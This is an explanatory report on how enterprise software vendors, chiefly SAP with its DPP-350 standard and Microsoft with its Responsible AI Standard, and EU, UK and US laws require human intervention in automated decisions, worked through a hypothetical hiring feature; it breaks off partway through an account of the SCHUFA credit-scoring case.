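# Human-intervention requirements for automated decisions in enterprise AI product standards

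## Automated decisions, product standards and the ways a human can intervene

A human-intervention requirement is a rule that software must let a person examine and change the decisions it makes automatically. Both laws and the internal rulebooks of companies that sell business software contain such rules. One of these companies is SAP, a German firm whose programs handle accounting, purchasing and hiring for other organisations. The *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz, Welsch and Wieczorek, 2023) lists SAP's requirement under the code DPP-350: "Allow human intervention for all automated decision processes."

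The verb "allow" is ambiguous. If an employer uses software that rejects job applicants, the rule could mean that a person reviews every rejection before it goes out, that someone in the personnel department may choose to step in if they notice something odd, or that a rejected applicant may ask for a person to look again. Each reading leads to a different product, with different screens, different staffing and different odds for an applicant whom the software has wrongly rejected. A development team has to pick one reading or some mixture, because the rule doesn't specify which it requires.

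The vendor builds the software, and the customer uses it to make decisions about people. EU law on artificial intelligence calls them the provider and the deployer. The affected person is the subject of the decision, and the reviewer examines it. Human intervention concerns a particular decision, while human oversight covers all the arrangements by which people understand, monitor, correct and stop a system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, treats intervention as one part of oversight. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists three forms of intervention, in which a person overrides, suspends or disregards an output.

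### What a product standard is

A product standard is a vendor's internal list of requirements that each of its products must meet before release. SAP's programming guidelines, in the chapter *Correctness and Quality*, describe such standards as normal in most organisations that develop professional software.

Most of the requirements are mundane. SAP's *Product Standards*, a public guide, includes UA-010, which requires help texts to ship at the same time as the software, and UXC-012, which prescribes the typeface. DPP-350 has the same format, with a letter code (for data protection and privacy), a number and a sentence. *Built-in Security and Quality* (Thelo and Obrock, 2022) lists twelve product standards, including "Security & DPP", and describes them as non-functional requirements, which concern a product's qualities rather than the tasks it performs. Human intervention is unusual among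 them because a tester can't check it just by looking at a screen, as with a typeface. Whether a person can really intervene depends partly on people the vendor does not employ.

An ethics policy is further removed from the code. SAP's *Global Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics Policy* (2022) set out principles for employees and left the form of human oversight to be decided case by case. The current version, in force since June 2026, is public and requires teams to follow the product standards, which it marks as internal. Outsiders can therefore read the principle more easily than the requirement that implements it, and they know the wording of DPP-350 from the 2023 handbook. Published commitments are uncommon. In the handbook's May 2026 edition, Lombana Diaz and Welsch cite an assessment of 2,972 companies in which 12.4% had a policy to ensure human oversight.

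Regulators and courts enforce the law against a company, whereas a product standard binds the vendor's own teams and gives a rejected applicant no right that she could take to court. SAP nevertheless lists "translating legal and contractual requirements into software requirements" among the purposes of standardisation. European data protection law places its duties for automated decisions mainly on the organisation that decides about people, usually the customer, and focuses on decisions with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, such as refusing a job or a loan. DPP-350 instead instructs developers and covers "all" automated decision processes. SAP concedes in its 2022 policy that it may know little about what customers do with its products. Its developers therefore cannot sort serious uses from trivial ones in advance, which is one likely reason for the wider wording.

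What gives a product standard its force is its place in the release process. SAP describes the steps in a white paper on Cloud ALM, a tool with which customers set up and run their SAP systems:

- Developers write up each piece of work on a template that already contains the required product standards.
- Every code change runs through automated tests, and testers add results from manual checks, for instance on accessibility.
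- A central tool stores the evidence that the product meets the standards, and a test evaluation report sets out the results.
- New features reach customers every two weeks, and only after a release decision meeting has recommended it.

The gate is even stricter for security. According to Thelo and Obrock, a positive release decision requires that the team has followed the whole secure development process and that the security check has found no issues.

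The ethics policy has its own, earlier check. SAP's training material describes an impact assessment for every AI use case, after which reviewers examine high-risk cases, including those with automated decision-making, and decide whether they should go ahead. The product standard governs what the finished feature must be able to do. The word "allow" is again ambiguous here, because an "override" button would pass a test under one reading and fail under another.

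### Decisions and recommendations

An automated decision is an outcome about a person that software produces and puts into effect without a person deciding the case, whereas a recommendation has no effect until a person acts on it. The same model with the same scores can produce either. Hiring software makes automated decisions if it emails refusals to applicants itself, and recommendations if it puts their names in a recruiter's queue under the label "suggest rejection". The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) includes systems that run on fixed rules as well as those that use AI, so a single line of code that turns away every applicant without a driving licence also makes automated decisions.

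SAP's 2023 handbook uses this boundary to sort risky projects from ordinary ones. Its questionnaire for development teams covers "fully or partially automated decision making" but excludes "any recommender system". The distinction is less clear in practice, because people often accept what the software suggests. The EDPS argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. It calls this "quasi-automation", a term from Wagner (2019). Its example is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool.

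The EDPS does not go as far as calling such tools automated decision systems, but it wants an organisation whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the system is operating on its own and to supervise it accordingly. That seems a sensible default for the customer but an awkward one for the vendor, which cannot observe before release whether a recruiter will read each file or click "confirm all". The vendor can, however, decide whether to include a "confirm all" button.

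Data protection law makes a related distinction by treating a decision as solely automated when it is taken without meaningful human involvement. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on the EU rules, interprets "solely automated" the same way. If a recruiter approves a list without reading it, the decision may therefore still count as solely automated, regardless of how the product labels it on screen.

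### Before, during and after the decision

A person can intervene before a decision takes effect, while the system runs, or after the decision. Before it takes effect, a reviewer examines one case and can prevent the harm entirely. While the system runs, someone monitors the stream of decisions and may halt or correct it. After a decision such as a refusal has been issued, the reviewer can only reverse it. The EDPS considers real-time oversight, which covers the first two stages, the most consequential because an operator can still act before the output affects anyone.

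SAP's 2022 policy has three named designs that roughly line up with these moments.

*Human-in-the-loop* is a design in which people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, before the decision takes effect. In hiring, a cycle is one application, which the software takes in and scores to produce an outcome. The definition requires only that people be able to intervene, so a product that lets a recruiter pause any application would meet it even if no recruiter ever did. Even this design, the strictest of the three, therefore does not require a person to review every case.

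*Human-on-the-loop* means that people can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. For example, a recruiter monitoring the running system might see the share of rejections jump overnight and switch the feature off. SAP's definition covers monitoring in operation but does not expressly include the ability to change an individual applicant's result, although people usually understand the term to include intervening when needed. Because people review fewer cases under this design, the policy requires extensive testing and governance wherever a team chooses it.

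*Human-in-command* is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and to decide when and how to use it. That can include not using it in some situations, setting how much discretion people keep, or making sure they can override the system's decisions. The override links this design to intervention after a decision, but only loosely, because human-in-command also covers choices made beforehand. For example, an employer who chooses not to use the software on applications for senior posts is also in command, and has acted before there was any decision to reverse.

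These definitions closely follow the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The law firm Kramer Levin, summarising the guidelines in *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, adds that in many cases human-in-the-loop is not possible or necessarily desirable. If DPP-350 required human-in-the-loop everywhere, SAP would be demanding a design for all its products that is often impractical according to the source of its definitions. For this reason, and because the policy leaves the choice of design to each case, SAP probably did not mean "allow" in its strictest sense. More plausibly, every automated decision process must have some way for a person to intervene, and the team decides how strong a form of intervention the use case needs.

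All three designs describe what the people who run a system can do, but none gives the affected person a role. An override function is of little use to an applicant who has no way to get anyone to use it. The reading that a rejected applicant may ask for review depends on another part of the 2022 policy, which requires that products that make automated decisions be able to explain them on request, well enough to give the person grounds to challenge the outcome.

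### Six hundred rejections a day

A hypothetical hiring feature illustrates the differences. A vendor sells it to a large employer, where it receives 2,000 applications a day. It proposes to reject 600 of them and passes the other 1,400 to a recruiter. Of the proposed rejections, 5% are wrong, so 30 of the people it proposes to reject each day meet the employer's own criteria and would have been kept by a careful recruiter. The other 570 rejections are correct, but nobody knows in advance which are which.

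If "allow" means that a person reviews every case, the software must hold all 600 rejections until a reviewer has opened and decided each one. At five minutes a file, that takes 50 hours of work a day, or six to seven full-time staff; at one minute a file, it takes 10 hours. Reviewers see all 30 wrong rejections, but scattered among 570 correct ones. Once a person really decides each case, the feature only makes recommendations, so a rule about automated decisions no longer applies to it.

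If the rule means that a person may step in, the software must let an authorised recruiter open any of the 600 files, change the result and halt the batch, but it need not make her do so. The rejections go out by default, so if nobody looks, all 30 errors stand even though the product complies with the rule. If the recruiter checks one in ten, the rate that the EDPS checklist gives as an example for auditing decision logs, she opens 60 files and can expect to find three of the errors. Correcting them leaves 27. Her check helps more if the three errors have a common cause, such as the software misreading foreign degree certificates, because she can then stop the feature and have the whole batch run again.

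If human intervention means that the applicant may ask for review, all 600 rejections take effect. The product then needs a way to receive requests and retrieve the applicant's file, and the employer needs a reviewer with the authority to reverse the rejection while the post is still open. The workload depends on who asks. If one in ten applicants asks, and those rightly and wrongly rejected are equally likely to do so, the reviewer gets 60 requests, three of them from people wrongly rejected. That is the same number of errors as the random check finds. If half of the wrongly rejected applicants ask, the reviewer sees 15 of the 30 errors, but applicants would need some idea that the software had erred, which a two-line refusal doesn't give them.

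The usual reasons for the rule are error correction, dignity, accountability and legal compliance, and they support different readings of it. In SAP's *Fairness, Transparency, and Human Involvement*, Sebastian Wieczorek, the company's head of AI ethics, who co-wrote the 2023 handbook, argues from error correction. Software trained on biased hiring records can repeat the bias quickly and on a large scale, so people must be able to limit the damage and reverse it. That favours early intervention, or at least close monitoring. SAP's 2022 policy also appeals to human autonomy and dignity, which arguably support the applicant's right to a hearing even when the rejection was correct. The accountability argument starts from the policy's premise that AI systems "are not morally accountable agents". Wieczorek adds that SAP will not shift responsibility for tasks with human consequences to its products,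 so somebody must be able to change the outcome, at whatever stage. On legal compliance, the EDPS notes that both the data protection regulation for EU institutions and the EU's AI Act provide for human intervention, in different contexts, so a vendor that sells across Europe needs the capability in some form. Of the four reasons, error correction is the easiest for vendors to take too far. In the EDPS's view, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a design fault and should stay out of production until it is fixed. An employer with 30 wrongly rejected applicants a day would have to ask whether its hiring feature is such a system.

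## What SAP, Microsoft and other vendors require of their products

SAP and Microsoft have published enough of their internal rules to show what they require of development teams. SAP has released a four-sentence summary of its product standard and a longer ethics policy, while Microsoft has released a procedure with numbered steps. Both sets of rules mainly require that someone be able to intervene, and neither requires a person to review every automated decision. They differ in which software they cover and how much a team has to prove.

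### The four parts of DPP-350

Human intervention is one of four parts of DPP-350, as Lombana Diaz and Welsch summarise it in the August 2023 edition of SAP's handbook:

- *Human intervention:* the product must allow it for all automated decision processes.
- *Transparency:* the product must be open about its use of AI when it processes personal data.
- *Bias:* the AI methods must not lead to inaccuracies that harm the rights of the people whose data the product uses.
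- *Safeguards:* developers must protect the personal data that they use to train AI models.

The parts on transparency, bias and safeguards all concern AI and personal data. The sentence on human intervention mentions neither, so read literally, it also covers software with fixed rules, such as a filter that rejects applicants without a driving licence. It would also cover a program that reorders printer paper, but the standard appears among the data protection rules, which suggests that SAP meant decisions about people.

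Developers can provide transparency and implement safeguards themselves, but they can only "allow" intervention, because the person who intervenes usually works for the customer. That person also depends on the rest of the standard. For example, a recruiter who doesn't know that a model scored the applicants has little reason to check how the scores were produced.

Lombana Diaz and Welsch link the ethics policy to SAP's "existing" product standards, including DPP-350, so the requirement was in place before the handbook. The handbook's summary of the standard does not define intervention, identify who must be able to intervene or prescribe a test. A developer would need those details to settle what "allow" means. The full text, which is internal, might include them.

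### SAP's oversight clauses, stage by stage

SAP's 2022 ethics policy is more detailed, with eight clauses on human agency and oversight. The 2023 handbook assigns these clauses to five stages of development. A team identifies a use for AI in *ideation*, runs experiments to test its feasibility in *validation*, builds the AI function in *realisation*, fits it into a business process in *productisation* and delivers it to customers in *operations*.

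Before implementation, the team must define the system's "decision-making degrees of freedom", meaning how much the system may decide without a person. A hiring feature, for example, might be allowed to reject applicants who lack a legally required licence but only to rank the rest. A person must also set the system's target. The handbook lists the target under ideation and the degrees of freedom under both ideation and validation. If the limits are written down, a tester can later check whether the feature stays within them.

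The next clause in the handbook is headed "Decisions by an AI system may always be overruled by a human." The policy text under it is much weaker. It requires "appropriate human oversight" and gives a human's rights and freedoms priority over those of AI systems, but it contains neither "always" nor "overruled". The handbook describes itself as a general guide that doesn't replace existing policies, so the policy text is presumably binding, and a team could argue that monitoring alone satisfies it. DPP-350 partly addresses this by allowing intervention in every automated decision process, although being allowed to intervene is not quite the same as having the power to overrule a decision.

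SAP teams must introduce some form of human oversight where a decision by the company's AI may directly affect people, such as rejecting an applicant. The form is chosen case by case. Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command are examples, and a team may propose another.

Some use cases go to SAP's AI ethics steering committee. If the committee and a business unit cannot agree, the case moves up to the Sustainability Council, a group of senior leaders that can make a recommendation to the executive board. A product team that wants the lightest form of oversight for a sensitive feature may therefore have to defend that choice to people outside the team.

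Two clauses require additional testing. One requires extensive testing for human-on-the-loop systems during both development and deployment. The other says that developers who connect AI systems or embed one in another should test and control each system and the combination. Combined systems can fail in ways that are hard for a reviewer to see. For example, one model might extract qualifications from CVs and pass them to another that ranks the applicants. If the first misreads a foreign degree, the second gives the applicant a low score, and a recruiter who sees only the score cannot tell where the error arose. A further clause, on explaining automated decisions, applies "as far as is practical".

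Lombana Diaz and Welsch list the clauses on overruling and on the choice of mechanism only under ideation and validation. From realisation onwards, the oversight clauses concern testing and explanation. Under the handbook, teams commit to human control early but have no later step to confirm that a person can overrule the finished product. If SAP checks this anywhere, it is probably in the release process, where teams must show that they have met the product standards. This gap in the handbook is a good reason to have a product standard as well as an ethics policy.

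The handbook's own example has the same gap. It follows a team at SuccessFactors, SAP's personnel software, that wants to automate a business process:

1. The team lists automated decision-making as a possible risk and sends its assessment to the AI ethics office.
2. It asks potential customers what they expect on transparency and human agency, and builds prototypes.
3. Data scientists look for a way to show the factors behind a particular decision.
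4. Designers put these explanations on the screen and add a control with which users can comment on the quality of the AI's recommendations.
5. A year after launch, the feedback shows that the predictions need to improve, and the team retrains the model with two new parameters.

None of the steps in the example involves building an override. The feedback control can improve next year's model, but it doesn't change the result for the person whose case prompted the comment. The example is only a short illustration, and by the fourth step it uses the word "recommendations", which would leave the decision to a person anyway. Still, a developer who copied it exactly would build a feature that explains outcomes well but has no way to reverse them.

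According to FutureCIO, SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, calls the company's ethics policy "strict" and understands it to require human oversight in every AI use case, including those with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. FutureCIO also reports that people make the final decision. SAP's training material describes a human-in-the-loop element in only "most" AI scenarios. One of its examples is SAP Cash Application, which matches incoming payments to invoices and has accountants validate the matches that fall below a confidence threshold.

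A threshold of this kind sends doubtful cases to a person but lets confident mistakes through. This may be sensible in accounting, where someone's livelihood rarely depends on one payment match. In a hiring feature with the same design, a recruiter would see the borderline rejections but miss an applicant whom the model had rejected with high confidence because it misread her degree. Herzig's description fits this design if "oversight" includes setting the threshold and monitoring the results, but not if it requires a person to make the final decision in each case.

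### SAP's policy since 2022

SAP has since revised the policy twice. For the second version, it adapted its principles from UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and human oversight became the sixth of ten. EPI-USE Labs' *SAP's AI ethics*, a blog article from a company that supplies software for SAP systems, quotes part of that principle. The new version keeps the phrase "appropriate human oversight", but the rights that take priority over those of AI systems are those of "affected individuals" instead of "a human". This means the person subject to the decision, whereas the 2022 wording could have meant the operator. The principle still doesn't give that person a way to exercise those rights, such as a button or a form.

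Version 3.0 took effect on 15 June 2026. It lists compliance with SAP's Product Standards among the requirements that apply across multiple principles, so teams cannot treat the standards as only a privacy matter. The clause doesn't name individual standards, but it keeps DPP-350 binding if that standard is still in force. It doesn't show whether the 2023 wording of DPP-350 has changed. Human oversight remains the sixth principle, titled "Human Oversight and Determination".

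SAP's 2022 policy applied only to AI systems that SAP developed, but the current version also covers suppliers' AI that SAP embeds in its products, resells or uses internally. This matters for human intervention because a vendor may build a hiring feature around a model that it bought. SAP acknowledges that its level of control depends on whether it developed or trained a component itself. It can let a reviewer override a purchased model's decision, but it may be unable to explain well to the reviewer why the model scored an applicant as it did. Partners that SAP endorses, and those whose products extend SAP's own, must also follow the policy and go through the ethics assessment. For other partners, the policy is a recommendation.

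Version 3.0 also requires developers to build logging into AI systems and to monitor the systems throughout their life, partly to catch drift in their behaviour early. For example, a recruiter who reopens a rejection three weeks later needs to know what data the software used and what it produced at the time. Without a record, she can still form her own view of the applicant, but she can't tell whether the same error affected anyone else.

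In the May 2026 edition of the handbook, Lombana Diaz and Welsch keep the five development stages but rename them the SAP Business AI Lifecycle. They also mention SpeakOut, a channel through which users and affected people, inside or outside SAP, can anonymously raise concerns about an AI system. An anonymous report might alert SAP to a faulty feature, but it is less suited to reopening one applicant's rejection, since a reviewer can't examine a case without knowing whose it is.

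### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft's rules show more clearly how a company turns a value into a requirement. Its AI principles page presents accountability partly as a question of how oversight can keep people "accountable and in control". Developers can agree with this aim without changing how they work. In June 2022, Microsoft (2022) released the second version of its *Responsible AI Standard*, which divides the principles into goals and the goals into requirements, defined by Microsoft as steps its teams must take.

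Goal A5, the last of five accountability goals, is for AI systems to "include capabilities that support informed human oversight and control". It applies to all AI systems.

Under requirement A5.1, the team must identify who will troubleshoot, manage, operate, oversee and control the system during and after deployment, and record their responsibilities in an impact assessment. For a hiring feature, these people might be a recruiter who can reverse a rejection and an administrator who can switch the feature off. DPP-350, at least in its public summary, has no equivalent, so a team could easily build an override without making anyone responsible for using it.

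Under A5.2, the team works out what those people need from the product, including screens, alerts, reports and training materials. Microsoft lists five things that an overseer must be able to understand:

1. what the system is intended for
2. how to interact with it effectively
3. how to interpret its behaviour
4. when and how to override it, intervene in it or interrupt it
5. how to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its outputs

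The fourth item requires more than a way to override the software. A recruiter can quickly learn how to reverse a rejection, but knowing when to do so is harder because she needs some idea of where the software tends to go wrong, for instance with career breaks or foreign certificates. The fifth item addresses the risk that a person who has all this information may still accept whatever the software proposes. It requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of this tendency, which may not be enough to overcome it.

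Under requirement A5.3, the team must design these elements "when possible". It may not be possible if another company builds the screens, and Microsoft must then give that company guidance on human oversight. This is a realistic concession for a firm that sells AI models and services as components, but it means that the affected person's protection can depend on whether another developer follows the guidance. The remaining requirements, A5.4 to A5.7, cover testing whether people can carry out the oversight functions.

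Under A5, the team itself identifies the elements that overseers need, and the phrase "override, intervene, or interrupt" offers alternatives, so A5 may not require every decision to be reversible. A team could plausibly meet the requirement with an emergency stop for the whole hiring feature and no way to change one applicant's result. It would have to document that choice, name the people responsible and test the arrangement, so a reviewer inside Microsoft could object. DPP-350, by contrast, requires intervention for "all" automated decision processes, but its public summary doesn't require a team to show its reasoning.

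A separate goal, T1, covers AI systems whose outputs inform decisions by or about people. The team must identify the people who will use the outputs to make decisions and the people who are subject to those decisions. The design must help both groups understand the system's intended uses, interpret its behaviour and remain aware of automation bias. The team must document how the design does this and test whether each group can interpret the system "reasonably well".

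T1 therefore covers the rejected applicant, whom A5 leaves out unless she is one of the system's overseers. Of the five items in A5.2, T1 omits the one on overriding or interrupting the system, so she may learn how the software works without gaining any way to have a person look at her case. T1 is still demanding, because applicants don't normally see the recruiter's screen, and a team that took the goal seriously would have to think about what to tell them in the refusal email.

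T1 also covers software that only makes recommendations. A tool that puts applicants in a queue marked "suggest rejection" informs a decision about people, even though a recruiter makes the decision. DPP-350, as worded, would not cover that tool. Microsoft's broader coverage seems the better choice because people often accept what software suggests.

### Microsoft's 2026 revision

Microsoft has since rebuilt the standard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a consultation with more than 80 employees from over 30 teams and an analysis of more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. The new version has a Developer Chapter for AI that Microsoft builds and, for the first time, a Deployer Chapter for other companies' AI applications that Microsoft deploys.

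The Developer Chapter sets different rules for AI models, for platform services that customers use to build their own systems, and for finished applications. Core requirements always apply at each level, while scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as AI agents or chatbots that hold emotionally sensitive conversations. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), which announced the report, explains that this split allows the scenario requirements to change as capabilities and risks do. For a hiring feature, this could mean stricter rules once the feature starts to act on its scores instead of only displaying them.

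Both documents describe the structure of the new standard but don't set out its clauses. They don't show whether the standard keeps A5.2's list of five, or whether T1 still requires teams to consider the people subject to a decision. So the 2022 text, though no longer current, is still the more informative guide to Microsoft's detailed expectations.

The transparency report is more specific about agents. Microsoft wants people to be able to set approval gates, to activate, block or delete an agent, and to review its logs. An approval gate makes the agent stop until a person agrees, and Microsoft recommends it for sensitive or irreversible actions. Browse with Copilot, an agent that performs tasks on the web, has lighter controls. Users watch its actions as they happen and can interrupt or take over.

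Copilot Cowork, which became generally available in June 2026, works inside a company's Microsoft 365 programs and can send emails or schedule meetings. The user must explicitly approve every action that sends or modifies content, unless she already gave permission in her initial instructions. This is closer to a review than anything in A5, since the action doesn't happen until a person agrees. But the exception could be large, because a recruiter who begins with an instruction to send 600 rejections may have approved them all before seeing any of them.

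Approving an action also differs from examining the decision behind it. The recruiter may check that an email is polite and correctly addressed without asking whether the applicant should have received it. Microsoft avoids part of this problem by having its Cowork agent refuse requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance. For some decisions about people, the simplest safeguard may be to keep the software from making the judgement, which makes human intervention unnecessary.

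Microsoft also reviews certain products centrally before release. Between July 2025 and June 2026, its teams handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, and more than 450 of "Sensitive Uses", which include systems with a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities. More than 30% of the sensitive cases involved agents or systems with similar autonomy. The figures show that the review process is in regular use, but not how often reviewers demanded stronger human control, which would be more useful for judging the rule.

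### The requirements compared

| Rule | Systems covered | Capability or actual review | Who intervenes | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPP-350, as Lombana Diaz and Welsch summarise it (2023) | All automated decision processes | Capability | Unspecified | Compliance before release; no specific test in the summary |
| SAP, ethics policy (2022) | AI systems that SAP develops; since 2026 also suppliers' AI that it embeds, resells or uses | Depends on the design chosen for each case | Unspecified | Impact assessment; extra testing for human-on-the-loop and combined systems |
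| Microsoft, goal A5 (2022) | All AI systems | Capability, with guidance on when to use it | Named overseers, at Microsoft or elsewhere | Documented design; tests under realistic conditions |
| Microsoft, goal T1 (2022) | AI systems that inform decisions by or about people | Neither; requires understanding | Nobody under T1 itself | Tests of whether deciders and affected people can interpret the system |
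| Microsoft, revised standard (2026) | AI that Microsoft develops, and others' applications that it deploys | For deployed applications, a capability to override or halt | Trained operators | Documented risks; central review of sensitive uses |

The SAP and Microsoft rules overlap, but each covers cases the other doesn't. A fixed filter that rejects applicants without a driving licence falls under SAP's DPP-350, but probably not under Microsoft's standard, which is for AI systems. A model that recommends rejections falls under Microsoft's A5 and T1, but not under DPP-350 as long as a person really decides. To cover both cases, a vendor would need a rule that applies to any technology and includes recommendations as well as decisions.

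None of the five rules would by itself make a recruiter open all 600 proposed rejections in the earlier hiring example. SAP could bring this about by choosing a strict design for the case, and a customer could require it of its own staff. Microsoft does something similar in its own personnel department, where advisers remain responsible for reviewing and finalising the replies to employees that Copilot helps to draft. For workplaces it doesn't control, Microsoft requires only that the product provide the means of control. That is reasonable for a vendor, but a product's compliance with the vendor's standard doesn't show a customer that anyone is reviewing decisions.

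The two rules differ most in the proof they require. Under SAP's rule, a product manager can claim to "allow" intervention after adding one button. Under A5 of Microsoft's 2022 standard, she must also name the person who will press it, explain how that person will know when to press it, and plan a test. Microsoft's standard is therefore the better model for a company writing its own, although SAP's sentence is easier to remember and harder to narrow. The two would also work well together, with SAP's "all automated decision processes" as the scope and Microsoft's A5.1 to A5.3 as the method.

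Most companies seem to have published much less. Lombana Diaz and Welsch cite an assessment of 2,972 companies in which 12.4%, or roughly 370, had a human oversight policy. They mention the figure alongside reports from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, working with UNESCO, and from the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, but they don't specify which report it comes from, what counted as a policy, or how many of the companies sell software. The figure is therefore weak evidence about product standards. A company could have a policy in favour of human oversight without requiring its developers to build an override, or it could have a strict internal rule that no outside assessor has seen.

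## Which decisions fall under the requirement

DPP-350 covers "all automated decision processes", so a product team first has to work out which of its features make automated decisions about people. Data protection law attaches its duties to a narrower group, significant decisions that are solely automated. Four questions settle whether a feature belongs to that group:

1. Does the software produce a decision, or only information that someone may use later?
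2. Is the decision about a person?
3. Does it have a legal or similarly serious effect on that person?
4. Is it solely automated, meaning that nobody is meaningfully involved in taking it?

If any answer is "no", the special legal rules don't apply, although the product standard still might. For example, DPP-350 covers software that automatically picks the order in which employees see training courses, even though the decisions it makes about people are rarely serious.

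On the second question, blocking payments to a supplier is a decision about a person if the supplier is a self-employed plumber, but about a company if the supplier is a limited company. The same code handles both, and business software often keeps them in one list of suppliers. On the third question, the preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives two examples of serious effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

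The other two questions cause most of the difficulty. Whether a recruiter is meaningfully involved depends on her authority, her information and how she uses them in practice. It also isn't always clear which step in a chain of scores, rankings and emails is the decision.

### A ban with exceptions in the EU, permission with safeguards in the UK

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must offer the person at least human intervention, a chance to give their view and a way to contest the result.

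Article 22 doesn't apply if a person is meaningfully involved before the decision. Otherwise, the organisation usually has to make a person available afterwards. A vendor that builds only an override for the recruiter has provided for human involvement before the decision but not for intervention afterwards.

None of the exceptions fits hiring well. Consent is a weak basis because an applicant who wants the job can hardly refuse. The contract exception depends on how strictly "necessary" is read. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need automation to draw up a shortlist. An employer with 40 applications would struggle to make the same argument.

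The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The new Article 22A, in force since 5 February 2026, defines the same kind of decision, and the articles after it allow organisations to make such decisions if they provide safeguards. In March, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, began consulting on draft guidance titled *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The draft applies the term "automated decision-making" only to decisions that are both solely automated and significant. It covers tools from vendors as well as those an organisation builds itself. Its chapters on safeguards cover informing affected people about the decision and enabling them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

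A British employer that wants to reject applicants automatically now mostly needs to have the required safeguards in place, whereas before it first had to establish that it was allowed to do so at all. The main exception is sensitive information such as health data. To use it, the employer still needs explicit consent or must meet another specific condition, so a hiring feature that takes sick leave into account is restricted almost as much as it was under the old ban.

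### Whether the EU will follow

The EU may change its rule too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would have stated that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" in the three excepted cases, rather than giving people a right. It would also have applied the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

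A right and a permission differ mostly in emphasis, because the same three exceptions apply either way. The change to the contract exception matters more in practice. It would have weakened the most obvious objection to automated hiring, that recruiters have always been able to read applications.

The Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, has dropped most of the Commission's rewrite of Article 22. The Commission's wording still appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), from February, but that document mixes proposed text with deletions. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the article. The Council's draft of 21 May rewrites the article but keeps the existing "right not to be subject" and includes human intervention among the minimum safeguards.

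Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regrets this outcome. He notes that the clarification about contracts has moved from the article itself to recital 38, an explanatory passage that can influence how courts interpret the law but isn't binding in the same way. His institute had supported much of the Commission's reform, so both a supporter and an opponent of the reform thought the Council had retreated from it.

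The Council of the EU's draft mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), uses the same rights-based formula. The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) cites a forecast of February 2027 for the Parliament's position. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree, and a vendor would be unwise to design for the Commission's version.

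### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, which include those on jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. A tool falls outside the rules if a person who can interpret its output also considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. The regulations that contain these rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. They must then tell people about it in advance and, with some exceptions, such as for certain hiring tools, let them opt out.

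An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The regulator dropped that phrase in 2025, which took many recommendation tools out of the rules.

Colorado's 2024 AI act takes the broader approach. As passed, it covers AI systems that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in one. An output can be a substantial factor if it assists in the decision and is capable of altering the outcome, so a score that a recruiter reads and weighs could qualify. The act was due to start on 1 February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 after failing to agree on a rewrite in August 2025. Vendors should check for later amendments before relying on the 2024 wording.

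| Rule | Default for solely automated significant decisions | Does it cover a recommendation that a person really considers? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Forbidden, with three exceptions | Usually not | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Allowed with safeguards; stricter for sensitive data | Usually not | 5 February 2026 |
| California regulations | Allowed with notice and, in many cases, an opt-out | No | 1 January 2026; existing uses must comply by 1 January 2027 |
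| Colorado AI act, as passed in 2024 | Allowed with duties for developer and deployer | Yes, if it is a substantial factor | Postponed to 30 June 2026 |

A hiring feature sold in all four places may be covered in some and not in others. If a recruiter carefully considers each suggestion, Colorado's 2024 wording could still cover the feature, but California's would not. The simplest solution is for the vendor to classify the feature under the broadest rule and then decide which legal duties apply in each market.

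### When a score is already the decision: SCHUFA

In the EU, a company can make an automated decision even if it never refuses anyone anything. The EU Court of Justice reached this conclusion on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA uses personal data to calculate how likely people are to meet their payment commitments, and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses.

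A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general, but would not disclose the individual factors or their weights, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

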